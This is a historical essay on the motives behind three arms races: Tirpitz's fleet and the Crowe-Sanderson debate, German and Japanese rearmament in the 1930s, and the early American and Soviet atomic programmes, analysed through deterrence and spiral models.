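Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, was thinking about Britain before he took office. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter to Admiral von Stosch from February 1896, he complained that German policy had overlooked the political value of naval power. He thought that in many cases the navy, not the army, made Germany worth having as an ally. He also suspected that a hard-headed Britain would rather have Germany as an enemy than as a neutral that grew rich at British expense. In 1897 he became head of the Imperial Naval Office and, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy" and asked for a fleet as "a political power factor".

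Germany passed its first navy law in 1898 and a more ambitious one in 1900. Tirpitz wanted two capital ships (the large armoured ships that decided battles at sea) for every three Britain had. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopaedia article *The Making of a Naval Race*, he believed this ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea.

Britain was slow to respond and still built its ships mainly with France and Russia in mind. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, claimed that the British had doubted whether Germany had the money, technology or organization for a first-class navy. Between 1904 and 1907, Japan destroyed Russia's sea power and Britain settled its main quarrels with France and Russia, which left Germany as the obvious naval rival.

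In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with so many heavy guns that it made earlier battleships look obsolete. Germany adopted the new type in its navy law of the same year and planned to build three large ships a year. An amendment in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

The result was the British navy scare of 1909. Many people in Britain suspected that Germany was building ships faster than it admitted, while many Germans expected a British attack at any moment. Britain's Liberal government began a massive construction programme and raised new taxes, even though the taxes set off a constitutional crisis. The German government found it much harder to raise money, and critics inside and outside it began to argue that the army should come first again. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow, who had supported the fleet for a decade, now asked Tirpitz whether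 Germans really had nothing to fear if Britain attacked to destroy the navy before it became too strong. He hoped to push Tirpitz into concessions that would ease the tension, and Tirpitz felt that Bülow had deserted him.

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to explore an agreement. The talks failed, and Germany enlarged its naval programme again that year. But its leaders were by then more worried about the French and Russian armies, and they also put through large increases in the German army in 1912 and 1913. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany thus had 58 per cent of the British number, four ships short of Tirpitz's two-thirds, but it had gained very little from coming so close.

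### The risk fleet

Tirpitz's officials explained the idea behind the programme in a draft memo of February 1900, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). The most obvious way to hurt Britain, they wrote, was to attack its merchant ships with cruisers, but cruisers needed fortified bases overseas, and Germany could never match Britain's. Britain's other weakness was that it had no large army at home, so it would be open to invasion if its home fleet lost a battle. A German fleet strong enough to take on the home fleet would therefore make Britain afraid to attack, even if Britain was likely to win.

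The officials calculated that the law of 1898 would give Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's and that the new law would raise this to two-thirds. They expected critics to object that Britain would build more ships. They answered that a navy as large as Britain's would have to devote most of its effort to replacing old ones. By 1920 the replacements alone would come to nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the first law. Germany would also keep two-thirds of its battle fleet's tonnage in service, twice the British proportion, and would train its crews better. British recruiters already had trouble finding enough men.

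Tirpitz's case depended heavily on these assumptions about what Britain could do, and they were wrong. Britain found the money and men it needed. It also settled its quarrels with France and Russia, so it had less reason to fear what they might do to a weakened British navy.

A risk fleet could serve either a security motive or a power motive. The officials drafted their memo under the heading of securing Germany against an English attack, and they wrote that a strong battle fleet would "ensure the peace". But if Britain would not risk its fleet by attacking Germany, it would also hesitate to risk it over a colony or a coaling station. According to 1914-1918-online, Tirpitz meant to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as its equal among world empires. He could sincerely have wanted both security and power. A rival could have told which motive Germany had only from what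 it did with the finished fleet, and Germany never finished it.

The plan was also an odd choice for a state that wanted only to be safe. Until the fleet was large enough to deter Britain, it gave Britain a reason to attack while attacking was still easy. Germany would have to spend many years in greater danger to be safer later, if all went well. A government might accept that risk if it was already very frightened of Britain, or if it expected to gain something at the end.

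### Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply

British officials faced the same problem of interpretation at the time. The most famous attempt to solve it is Eyre Crowe's *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907). Crowe, a Foreign Office official, reviewed two decades of colonial disputes in Africa, China and the Pacific. In his account, each dispute began with a hostile German act and ended with a British concession. He compared Germany to a professional blackmailer, who always comes back for more and whose trade usually collapses the first time a victim stands firm. His argument is essentially the deterrence model that Jervis described nearly seventy years later.

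Crowe offered two explanations of German policy. Germany might be deliberately seeking dominance in Europe and at sea, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence, or it might have no such plan and simply be pursuing trade, influence and new interests abroad by peaceful means as opportunities arose. He saw an obvious flaw in the first explanation, since Germany should then have kept Britain friendly until it was ready to strike, and it had done nearly the opposite. Confused statesmanship and an erratic Emperor could also account for most of the facts.

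Crowe argued that Britain did not need to decide whether Germany was planning for supremacy or had more modest aims. In either case, Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford. A government with modest aims could adopt larger ones at any time, and a Germany that drifted into supremacy would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. He feared that one state would have both the greatest army and the greatest navy. He advised against protesting about German shipbuilding, partly because protests would make the Germans more determined. Instead, he wanted Britain to lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the race was hopeless.

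This argument works better for ships than for diplomacy. If Britain needed a certain margin over the German fleet to be safe, it needed that margin whatever Germany intended. But Crowe also wanted Britain to stop making one-sided concessions, and that advice depends on Germany's motive, which he had left open. Refusing concessions makes sense against a blackmailer but may confirm the fears of a frightened state. Crowe partly allowed for this, since he also wanted Britain to announce that it would not obstruct peaceful German expansion.

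Crowe applied his reasoning about capability only to Germany. He recognized that a state supreme at sea would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear", but he thought other countries could tolerate British supremacy because Britain supported free trade and had an interest in their independence. A German reader could have objected that he was judging Britain by its intentions rather than its capability.

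Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, called Crowe's memorandum most valuable and directed that it be shown to the prime minister and four other colleagues, including Haldane. Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister, asked whether Crowe had given enough weight to Wilhelm II's restless character, since the whole situation might change suddenly under a different ruler.

Thomas Sanderson, the Foreign Office's most senior official until 1906, remembered the same disputes differently, and in February 1907 he wrote a reply that went through Crowe's examples. Crowe could not see how Britain's attempt to lease a strip of the Congo for a railway in 1894 would have harmed Germany. Sanderson pointed out that the lease would have put Britain on the western border of German East Africa, when Britain was already to the north and south-west. During the South African war, Britain had seized three large German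 mail ships almost simultaneously, searched two of them from top to bottom and found nothing. Sanderson thought the British would have called this intolerable if anyone had done it to them.

Sanderson saw Germany as a new power, over-eager and touchy, with strong and discontented neighbours on both sides. It bargained hard and often behaved badly, but he thought it would be irrational for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain, though it might well want better chances if one came. He wrote that to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the empire must seem like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe", whose gouty fingers and toes nobody could approach without hearing a scream. He concluded that it would be a misfortune if Germans came to believe that Britain would block them wherever they tried to expand.

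The two men were closer on policy than this suggests. Sanderson also opposed important concessions unless Britain got something in return, and Crowe noted in the margin that he himself had said practically the same. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret German conduct. Crowe thought Britain had repeatedly made concessions to win German friendship and never received it. Sanderson described a Germany close to what Glaser would later call an insecure greedy state. If he was right, Britain needed to take more care to reassure Germany than Crowe did. The Foreign Office took no further action on Sanderson's reply.

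### What the evidence shows about German motives

German naval leaders' own papers contain evidence of both motives, power and security. Tirpitz's letter of 1896 combines a wish to go out into the world with a suspicion that Britain would welcome a war. The 1900 memo emphasizes protection, but the officials who drafted it were answering objections to an expensive programme and had reason to choose the most acceptable argument. The seizure of the mail ships shows how a single incident could strengthen both motives. It gave German shipowners good reason to fear the British navy, but Crowe reports that the Emperor used it to call for faster shipbuilding, on the grounds that only a lack of naval strength had kept Germany from pressing its interests harder.

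The ships' design is also hard to interpret as evidence of Germany's motives. Tirpitz intended to threaten the British navy in its home waters, so, as Weapons and Warfare explains, German builders gave their ships heavier armour against British guns. The added weight reduced their range and made them poorly suited to seizing distant colonies, which makes them look defensive. But they were well suited to the North Sea, where they threatened the fleet Britain depended on most. If Germany had only wanted to protect its coast, it could have relied more on mines, coastal guns and submarines. Eamonn Bellin, in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (2023), argues that Germany's preoccupation with battleships led it to neglect submarines. That suggests Germany wanted more than coastal defence, though mines and coastal guns would not have kept its trade routes open.

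Germany's response to offers of arms limits reflected divisions in Berlin more than any single German motive. Successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign-policy elite wanted an agreement with Britain, but Tirpitz was able to veto it. The Germans also wanted a British promise of neutrality in a continental war, which suggests that at least some of them valued the fleet for what they could get in exchange. The British wanted to hold the competition at as low a level as possible so that they could keep a clear superiority more cheaply. A Germany that sincerely feared the British navy would have had good reason to refuse those terms, so refusing a limit was not in itself a sign of greed.

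Germany's conduct after a threat had receded is the best evidence of a power motive. Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 freed Germany from serious danger in the east for some years, though it did not remove every threat. A state arming only from fear could have slowed down, but Germany threatened France over Morocco and then enlarged its naval programme in 1906 and 1908. It did have new worries, because the Moroccan crisis drew Britain and France closer together. But when its leaders became seriously alarmed about Germany's safety in 1911, they turned to the army. They had done most of their naval building while they felt fairly secure on land, which is hard to explain if fear was their main motive.

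### World power, blockade, politics and prestige

Many historians see the German fleet as part of a bid for world power and, as Ganz reports in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy*, as the instrument of an aggressive, expansionist policy at England's expense. Ganz leaves open whether Tirpitz wanted a deterrent or was preparing for an eventual war, but he notes that German warships appeared increasingly often and belligerently at trouble spots from Samoa to South Africa. The world-power interpretation fits the events after 1905 well but does less to explain why so many Germans were convinced that Britain was about to attack.

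Fear of a blockade is the most plausible security motive for Germany's naval buildup. Germany's overseas trade was growing quickly, and nearly all of it passed through waters that Britain could close. The fear was reasonable, since British planners prepared for a blockade and economic warfare in the years before 1914. But Germany was already building a large fleet by then, so those plans cannot explain why the buildup began. The fleet was also a poor defence against a blockade. During the war Britain closed the North Sea from a distance, and German battleships could not reopen it.

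Other explanations start inside Germany. The historians Ganz describes put domestic considerations first, even when they call the fleet an instrument of expansion. On this view, the government hoped a great national project would rally the middle classes behind the monarchy. The navy had enthusiastic supporters among educated Germans, and shipbuilders and their political allies had a direct interest in more orders. This support helps explain why the programme was so hard to stop. It explains less well why Tirpitz designed the fleet for use against Britain, since almost any fleet would have provided contracts and patriotic display.

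Prestige is another possible motive, and it does not fit neatly under either power or security. A state that arms for prestige wants other states to recognize its rank. Lawrence Sondhaus points out that people counted dreadnoughts as a measure of a country's strength, much as they later counted nuclear warheads. He quotes the West German politician Fritz Erler, who said in 1957 that atomic weapons were the mark of a world power, "as battleships were for Tirpitz and the Kaiser". Crowds in both countries went to see fleet reviews and ship launches, and the 1914-1918-online article describes how these displays fed national hostility even after Britain had effectively won the race.

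Wanting recognition is a positive motive, but Britain could have granted Germany some recognition without giving up territory or much else. Sanderson recommended consulting Germany early on any question where it could claim a voice, because being ignored made it disproportionately angry. Status can also be a negative motive, since a state that already considers itself a great power may fear losing its place as much as losing a province.

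In terms of Mueller's comparison of war and peace, ships bought for conquest or protection are useful because they change p, a state's chance of winning a war, whereas ships bought for prestige also raise the value of peace to their owner, since they bring it status even if they never fight. A rival might welcome that if the ships didn't change p as well. But they did, so Britain could not ignore sixteen new dreadnoughts, even though some Germans wanted them mainly for show. Prestige also makes arms limits harder to agree on, because a state that cares about rank may feel insulted by a lower limit than its rival's, even if the terms would leave it safe.

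Historians disagree about Britain's side of the race too. Scholars of German policy tend to stress how serious the German challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy think earlier accounts exaggerated its importance. They emphasize that the need to defend a worldwide empire against every possible enemy continued to influence British shipbuilding until 1914. If they are right, Britain would have built some of its new ships even without the German challenge. But by 1908 it was clearly taking account of the German battleships, and nobody disputes that it meant to stay ahead.

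### The cost to Germany's own security

The German fleet fails Glaser's test of whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. Germany's greatest dangers were on land, where it had powerful neighbours to the east and west. The navy took money that could have gone to the army, and it gave Britain a reason to side with those neighbours. The fleet also failed to attract the allies Tirpitz had hoped for. Weapons and Warfare argues that other European states resented British high-handedness but benefited from the security the British navy provided at sea, and preferred it to an unfamiliar German alternative.

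The race's contribution to the war is harder to judge. By 1914 British and German diplomats had learned to set the naval question aside, and 1914-1918-online concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war. It left both countries distrustful, however, and influenced how British leaders thought about Germany's invasions of Belgium and France. Defeat in the race also made German elites panic about losing their place as a world power, which helped make them willing to take risks in July 1914. Britain might have fought in any case, because it had long opposed any state that threatened to dominate the continent. But the naval programme, which Tirpitz's officials had presented as security against an English attack, made Britain a more determined enemy. In his memoirs, Tirpitz blamed British animosity and Germany's diplomats, although he had blocked the diplomats' attempts at an agreement.

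## German and Japanese rearmament in the 1930s

Historians disagree much less about what Hitler wanted from his armed forces than about what Tirpitz wanted from his fleet. Nazi Germany is probably the clearest modern case of a state that armed for conquest. Japan rearmed in the same years and also meant to expand, but it had stronger grounds for fear because it depended on other countries for oil and metals. Britain's attempt to conciliate Germany in 1935 failed, as did the firm line the United States took with Japan in 1941.

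### What Germany spent

In the late 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles limited its forces, Germany spent about 1 per cent of its national product on defence. The share rose steeply after Hitler took office in January 1933, but nobody knows exactly how far. Official figures end in 1933, as Abelshauser (1999) explains in *Kriegswirtschaft und Wirtschaftswunder*. The government hid some of its orders behind a dummy company called Mefo, whose bills looked like ordinary commercial credit. Estimates of total spending over the six budget years to 1938/39 range from 34 billion to 74 billion Reichsmarks. On the eve of war Hitler claimed 90 billion, which Abelshauser regards as psychological warfare.

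Two yearly series give an idea of the rise in military spending. *Entwicklung der Militärausgaben in Deutschland von 1925 bis 1944* (2017), a paper by the German parliament's research service, provides one, and Populo (2019), a student journal, provides the other. The British figures are from History Learning Site (2012). All figures are percentages of national product.

| Year | Germany (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) | Germany (Populo) | Britain (History Learning Site) |
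|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 3.2 | 3 | – |
| 1934 | 3.4 | 6 | – |
| 1935 | 5.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1936 | 7.6 | 13 | 5 |
| 1937 | 9.6 | 13 | 7 |
| 1938 | 18.1 | 17 | 8 |
| 1939 | – | 23 | 22 |

The German series differ most for 1936, for which DIW, a Berlin economic research institute, gives 11 per cent. They nearly agree for 1938, and *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) also puts that year's military burden at one-sixth of national income.

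German military spending was low in 1933 and 1934 because the army had few projects ready, not because Hitler was holding back. In February 1933 he told his cabinet to judge every publicly funded job scheme by whether it helped make Germany capable of fighting again. But with few military projects to fund, the government spent its money on roads and housing first. Even Krupp, the largest arms maker, reported no sizeable military orders until its 1934–35 business year.

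Germany bought even more arms after it reached full employment in 1936, although further borrowing to pay for them was already straining the economy. By 1938 half of all public spending went to the armed forces. Unemployment cannot explain this buildup, though for the first year or two rearmament might have looked like a scheme to create work, which Huntington would not have counted as an arms race.

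Harrison's comparison of munitions output shows that Germany bought as much between 1935 and 1939 as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together. Germany concentrated on weapons and stocks for immediate campaigns, which suited a state that expected to choose when and where to fight. Its adversaries couldn't make that choice, so they prepared for a long war. Historians disagree, though, about whether German leaders planned for short wars or ended up fighting them because they lacked the means for a long one.

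### The documents of 1936 and 1937

In August 1936 Hitler wrote a confidential memorandum that became the basis of the Four-Year Plan for the economy. Much of it (Hitler 1936, *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky*) reads as if a frightened government had written it. Hitler wrote that the Red Army was growing every year, that a Bolshevik victory would mean the annihilation of the German people, and that Germany therefore needed the best army in the world in the shortest possible time. The Soviet Union was in fact the only other country rearming on anything like the German scale, and it had started earlier.

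The economic part of the memorandum goes well beyond defence. Germany could not feed itself or find all its raw materials at home, and Hitler wanted synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber and low-grade German iron ore whatever they cost. But he described these measures as temporary relief and saw the lasting solution as more "living space", which Germany's political leaders would one day have to obtain. He ended by requiring the army and the economy to be ready for war within four years.

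A government that feared only a Soviet attack or another blockade could have stopped at the army and the synthetic fuel. Hitler was also interested in the east before he expressed alarm in 1936. According to Abelshauser, he told a conference of regional governors in July 1933 that Germany must be ready to step forward as heir to a Russia that Bolshevism had ruined. He wanted Russian land when he expected Russia to be weak, so the wish can hardly have come from fear of a strong Russia.

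Hitler put Hermann Goering, his air minister, in charge of the plan. *Minutes of a Cabinet meeting* records Goering telling ministers to expect a "showdown with Russia". In a December 1936 speech quoted in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he told industrialists, "We are already on the threshold of mobilization".

The most famous document is the Hossbach memorandum, an account of a meeting Hitler held on 5 November 1937 with his war minister, his foreign minister and the commanders of the three services. His military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote it five days later. In Hossbach (1937), *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, Hitler considers whether Germany could live by self-sufficiency or by trade and rejects both, partly because Britain controlled the sea routes. He argues that Germany needs farmland in Europe and can get it only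 by force, and that the question is where it can make "the greatest gain at the lowest cost".

Hitler planned to take Austria and Czechoslovakia first. He thought that annexing them would feed another five or six million people, provided Germany drove out three million of their inhabitants, and would supply men for about twelve new divisions. He meant to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because he expected German equipment to be ageing and other countries to have caught up after that. He would move sooner, perhaps in 1938, if civil war paralysed France or France went to war with another state.

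This deadline reflected a kind of fear, but Germany had created most of the danger itself. Its rearmament had made other states arm, which would eventually reduce its chance of winning. In Mueller's terms, p, the chance of winning, was near its peak, and W, the value of victory, was very high. A state seeking security in the same position could have offered to stop arming while it was ahead. Hitler instead concluded that Germany must attack while the others were still preparing their defences.

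Historians disagree about how much the Hossbach memorandum proves. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, point out that the service chiefs, not Hitler, had pressed for the meeting, because a steel shortage was delaying their programmes. On that account, a quarrel over supplies prompted the meeting. According to Times Higher Education, the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler was an expansionist but also an opportunist without a carefully worked-out plan. Taylor dismissed the memorandum because the events it described as opportunities for war never happened. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied, according to the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, that Hitler's intention to fight mattered more than the scenarios. History Learning's *The Hossbach Conference of 1937* adds that Timothy Mason thought Hitler was sounding out his colleagues, and that some historians suspect the memorandum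 was edited before the Nuremberg trials.

These objections mainly concern the timetable. If Hitler was an opportunist, as Taylor argued, Germany was still a greedy state in Glaser's sense. In the 1936 memorandum, which he wrote himself, Hitler already expressed a wish for land and demanded an army ready to take it.

### Britain, France and the Soviet Union respond

British ministers in the 1930s had none of these papers. The prosecutors at Nuremberg presented Hossbach's notes in November 1945 as a captured document, according to the trial transcript published by PHDN (1945). The ministers could read Hitler's call for land in the east in *Mein Kampf*, his book of the 1920s, but they could also listen to his many speeches about peace and equal rights. Germany did have real grievances, since Versailles had disarmed it while its neighbours stayed armed.

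In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of British tonnage, with a higher proportion for submarines. The British had sensible reasons to sign, because they also had to think about Japan and their navy could cope with a German fleet of that size. Tirpitz had resisted a naval agreement before 1914, so Hitler's offer of a limit looked like a sign of moderation to people who thought conciliation could have prevented the last war.

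The 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement barely constrained Hitler. The German navy was so small that the shipyards would need years to reach the limit even working as fast as they could, and the agreement did not limit the army and air force, which he needed first. A greedy state would therefore have signed as readily as one seeking security, so his signature should have changed Britain's estimate of his motives very little. The agreement also hurt Britain politically. In April 1935 Britain had joined France and Italy in condemning German breaches of Versailles, and two months later it accepted one without French agreement. Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, after Britain had promised to defend Poland.

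The spiral model misled British policy here, because an agreed limit could calm Germany only if it was arming out of fear. Britain began to rearm in 1935, but Harrison shows that the government tightly restricted the programme. Until March 1938 the government did not allow rearmament to interfere with normal trade, and officials feared financial instability more than attack. Most of the money went to ships and aircraft. Britain planned for a war of "limited liability", with no large army to send to the continent, until German troops entered Prague in March 1939.

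The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that this slowness was part of a strategy. Britain relied on a healthy economy and on advanced naval and air forces that would count in a long war. Britain was on the winning side, with American and Soviet help, but Tooze agrees that the strategy failed to deter. An attacker who hopes to win in a few months has little reason to worry about how strong the enemy will be years later.

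French preparations were similarly limited. Only the Soviet Union attempted a full counterweight, and by 1940 it was spending perhaps 20 per cent of its national income on defence. It had less industry and no unemployed workers, so it cut household consumption to pay for this. Its motives were not purely defensive, since in 1939 and 1940 it took territory from Poland, Finland, Romania and the Baltic states.

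Hitler interpreted British restraint much as the deterrence model would predict. By November 1937 he believed that Britain, and probably France, had already written off the Czechs, partly because of Britain's troubles in Ireland, India and the Far East and its loss of prestige when Italy conquered Abyssinia. His war minister and army commander warned him that France could still put stronger forces on Germany's western frontier. Both men lost their posts early in 1938. Their doubts suggest that earlier and larger rearmament in the west might have strengthened those urging caution in Berlin, though it might equally have persuaded Hitler to hurry. Harrison thinks that Germany's opponents would have had to rearm on a far larger scale than Germany to deter it, because the attacker had such advantages.

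The occupation of Prague made it publicly clear that Germany wanted power and not only security. Until then, each German demand had concerned German soil or German-speaking people, and a state with grievances that sought only security might have made the same demands. The Munich agreement of September 1938 had given Germany the Czech frontier districts and left the rest of the country unable to threaten anyone, but Hitler still occupied the Czech lands six months later. Britain's defence spending rose from 8 to 22 per cent of national product in a year, and war began in September 1939.

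### Japan's fear and its empire

Japan had few of the materials needed for a modern war. It bought about four-fifths of its oil and much of its scrap iron from the United States. Its officers had studied Germany's collapse in 1918 and concluded that a country without its own supplies could win battles and still lose the war, and they saw an empire as a way to get them. Jervis observes that countries would not have this reason for conquest if an international authority could guarantee their supplies, but no authority can do so.

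British and American leaders found it hard to see how their navies could threaten Japan. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British naval policy between the wars, told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis thinks he missed the point, because a navy large enough to protect Britain's own shipping could also cut off the trade of any other island country, whatever the British wanted.

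Japan acted out of both fear and greed. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, which offered coal, iron and farmland as well as a buffer against the Soviet Union. In 1937 Japan went to war with the rest of China. No foreign threat required it to rule so many Chinese, and many Japanese nationalists wanted to lead Asia for its own sake. The war also made Japan more dependent on American oil, because it consumed far more fuel and metal than the conquered areas supplied. Jervis notes that expansion tends to lead to further expansion in this way, because each gain needs protecting.

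Japan's naval race with the United States began in 1934. In March Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorized the navy to build up to the treaty limits, which it had not yet reached. Japan demanded equality instead of the three-fifths of American tonnage that the Washington treaty allowed it, and in December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan secretly began to build the largest battleships in the world.

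Leaving the treaty was a poor way for Japan to become safer. Many of its naval officers believed they needed 70 per cent of American strength to defend home waters, and the treaty allowed them 60. But the treaty also restrained the United States, which had many times Japan's industry. Harrison's munitions figures, in 1944 dollars, are similar for the two countries in the late 1930s, at $0.4 billion a year for Japan and $0.3 billion for the United States. They rose to $2 billion and $4.5 billion in 1941, and to $4.5 billion and $38 billion in 1943.

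Congress authorized a further 20 per cent increase in the American fleet in 1938. In July 1940, a few weeks after France fell, it authorized another of about 70 per cent. The 1940 programme was meant as much for the Atlantic as for the Pacific, but Japanese planners had to take all the ships into account. They estimated that their fleet had about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 and would have about 30 per cent by 1944.

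### The oil embargo

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States, Britain and the Dutch froze Japanese assets, and by August almost no oil was reaching Japan. President Roosevelt seems to have wanted a restriction he could tighten or relax, but officials in Washington turned it into a complete embargo by refusing to release the money Japan needed to buy oil. Japan had enough oil for perhaps a year and a half of war. To get more by agreement, it would have had to give up much of the territory it had taken, and in November the Americans asked it to leave Indochina and China. General Tojo, the prime minister, had already argued that withdrawing from China would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea.

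Mueller's comparison shows how greed and fear worked together. With S for the value of peace and L for the value of fighting and losing, war is the better choice when p, the chance of winning, is above

(S − L) / (W − L)

In this illustrative example, L is 1, and peace is worth 6 to Japan while its oil imports continue and 3 once they stop. Victory is worth 9 to a Japan that wants an empire and 5 to a hypothetical Japan that wants only to be safe. The table gives the lowest chance of winning at which each would go to war.

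| | Oil flows (S = 6) | Oil stops (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants an empire (W = 9) | above 0.63 | above 0.25 |
| Wants only safety (W = 5) | never | above 0.50 |

If Japanese leaders put their chance of winning at 0.4, only one of the four cases leads to war, in which Japan wants an empire and has lost its oil. Neither greed nor the embargo would have been enough alone, at least in 1941. The naval acts made waiting worse, because if Japan's chance of winning was going to fall to 0.1 by 1944, it would by then have had to accept whatever terms the United States offered.

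The American naval buildup and oil embargo worked against each other. New warships would deter Japan by lowering its chance of winning, but most were still years from completion. The embargo immediately made peace less attractive to Japan, while leaving its fleet as strong as before until its fuel ran down. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. He may have been right about the odds, but he did not account for how bad peace had come to look to Japan's leaders. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and moved to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies in the following weeks.

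The United States still had reason to stop selling oil to Japan, since the sales would have supplied the war in China and perhaps the next conquest. A partial embargo, or one that Japan could have ended without leaving China at once, might have worked better, but the Japanese government wanted an empire and might have used the time to take more territory. Firmness was the right policy towards Germany in 1935, when Hitler had much to gain but did not yet have the means to fight for it. In 1941 the same policy gave Japan, which already had the means to fight, a reason to do so soon. American officials had less claim to ignorance than the British, because they had been reading Japan's encrypted diplomatic messages for months.

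## The American and Soviet nuclear race

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States was already studying whether it could build an atomic bomb. Refugee scientists had pressed the American and British governments to start, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Germany might get a bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the Americans planned to have any. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as good as his colleagues. His warning also helped his case for a bigger programme.

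That summer the Americans moved from research to production, in what became the Manhattan Project (a name that advocates of a national AI programme have since borrowed). At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept only a small research project going, so the Americans were racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

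### The bomb without a German rival

Allied officials found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out, since there could be a project that the Allies had not detected. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. Samuel Goudsmit led the scientists of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to find out what the Germans had done. They studied captured documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable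 time.

The work continued at full speed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a bomb might end that war sooner. The project's leaders would also have had to explain its enormous spending to Congress if it produced nothing. Some officials had considered Japanese targets much earlier. According to Arjun Makhijani, they discussed Germany as the first target in May 1943 but apparently rejected it and suggested the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, instead. That choice partly reflected fear of Germany, because they thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

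Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, asked to leave because his reason for joining, to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, no longer applied. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and he published the story only in 1985. But Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, and had run the project on that basis.

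Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the usual story, that he left out of strong conviction, is too simple. At the time, Rotblat agreed to give a personal reason for leaving, which was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they were staying because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. None of these reasons depended on Germany, which helps explain why the programme continued after its original motive was gone. The CERN Courier reports that by 1944 many of the scientists had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after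 the war, yet few questioned whether they should continue.

### Stalin after Hiroshima

Soviet spies sent Moscow the British case for an atomic bomb in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city, but nobody acted on it. Stalin set up a small project a year later. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). A Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of the historian David Holloway's book says Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent.

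The bombing of Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put everything from uranium mining to bomb production under a nine-member committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet police and intelligence services, and told him to organize more spying on atomic work abroad. In January 1946, Stalin met the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov. In *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Kurchatov (1946) recorded that Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale" and saw no need to look for the cheapest methods. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. The first Soviet bomb, largely a copy of the American plutonium design, exploded in August 1949.

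Stalin armed mainly for security, but he did not expect an American attack soon. In Holloway's account, he saw that the United States was demobilizing, and he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, perhaps after Germany and Japan had recovered. His more immediate worry was that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace settlement. Some of them did hope to, including James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, who thought it would let him put political pressure on Moscow. Stalin therefore wanted a bomb as quickly as possible, and until he had one he wanted to look impossible to intimidate. His reasoning fit the deterrence model: he told his colleagues that if the West thought threats worked, it would go on making them.

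The postwar settlement that Stalin wanted to protect included control of Eastern Europe, most of which he had only just gained. A Pole could reasonably have seen a Soviet bomb that secured those gains as serving a power motive. Whether a state is gaining power or keeping what it has depends partly on the starting date. Stalin probably fits Glaser's category of the insecure greedy state better than that of a state driven only by security or only by greed.

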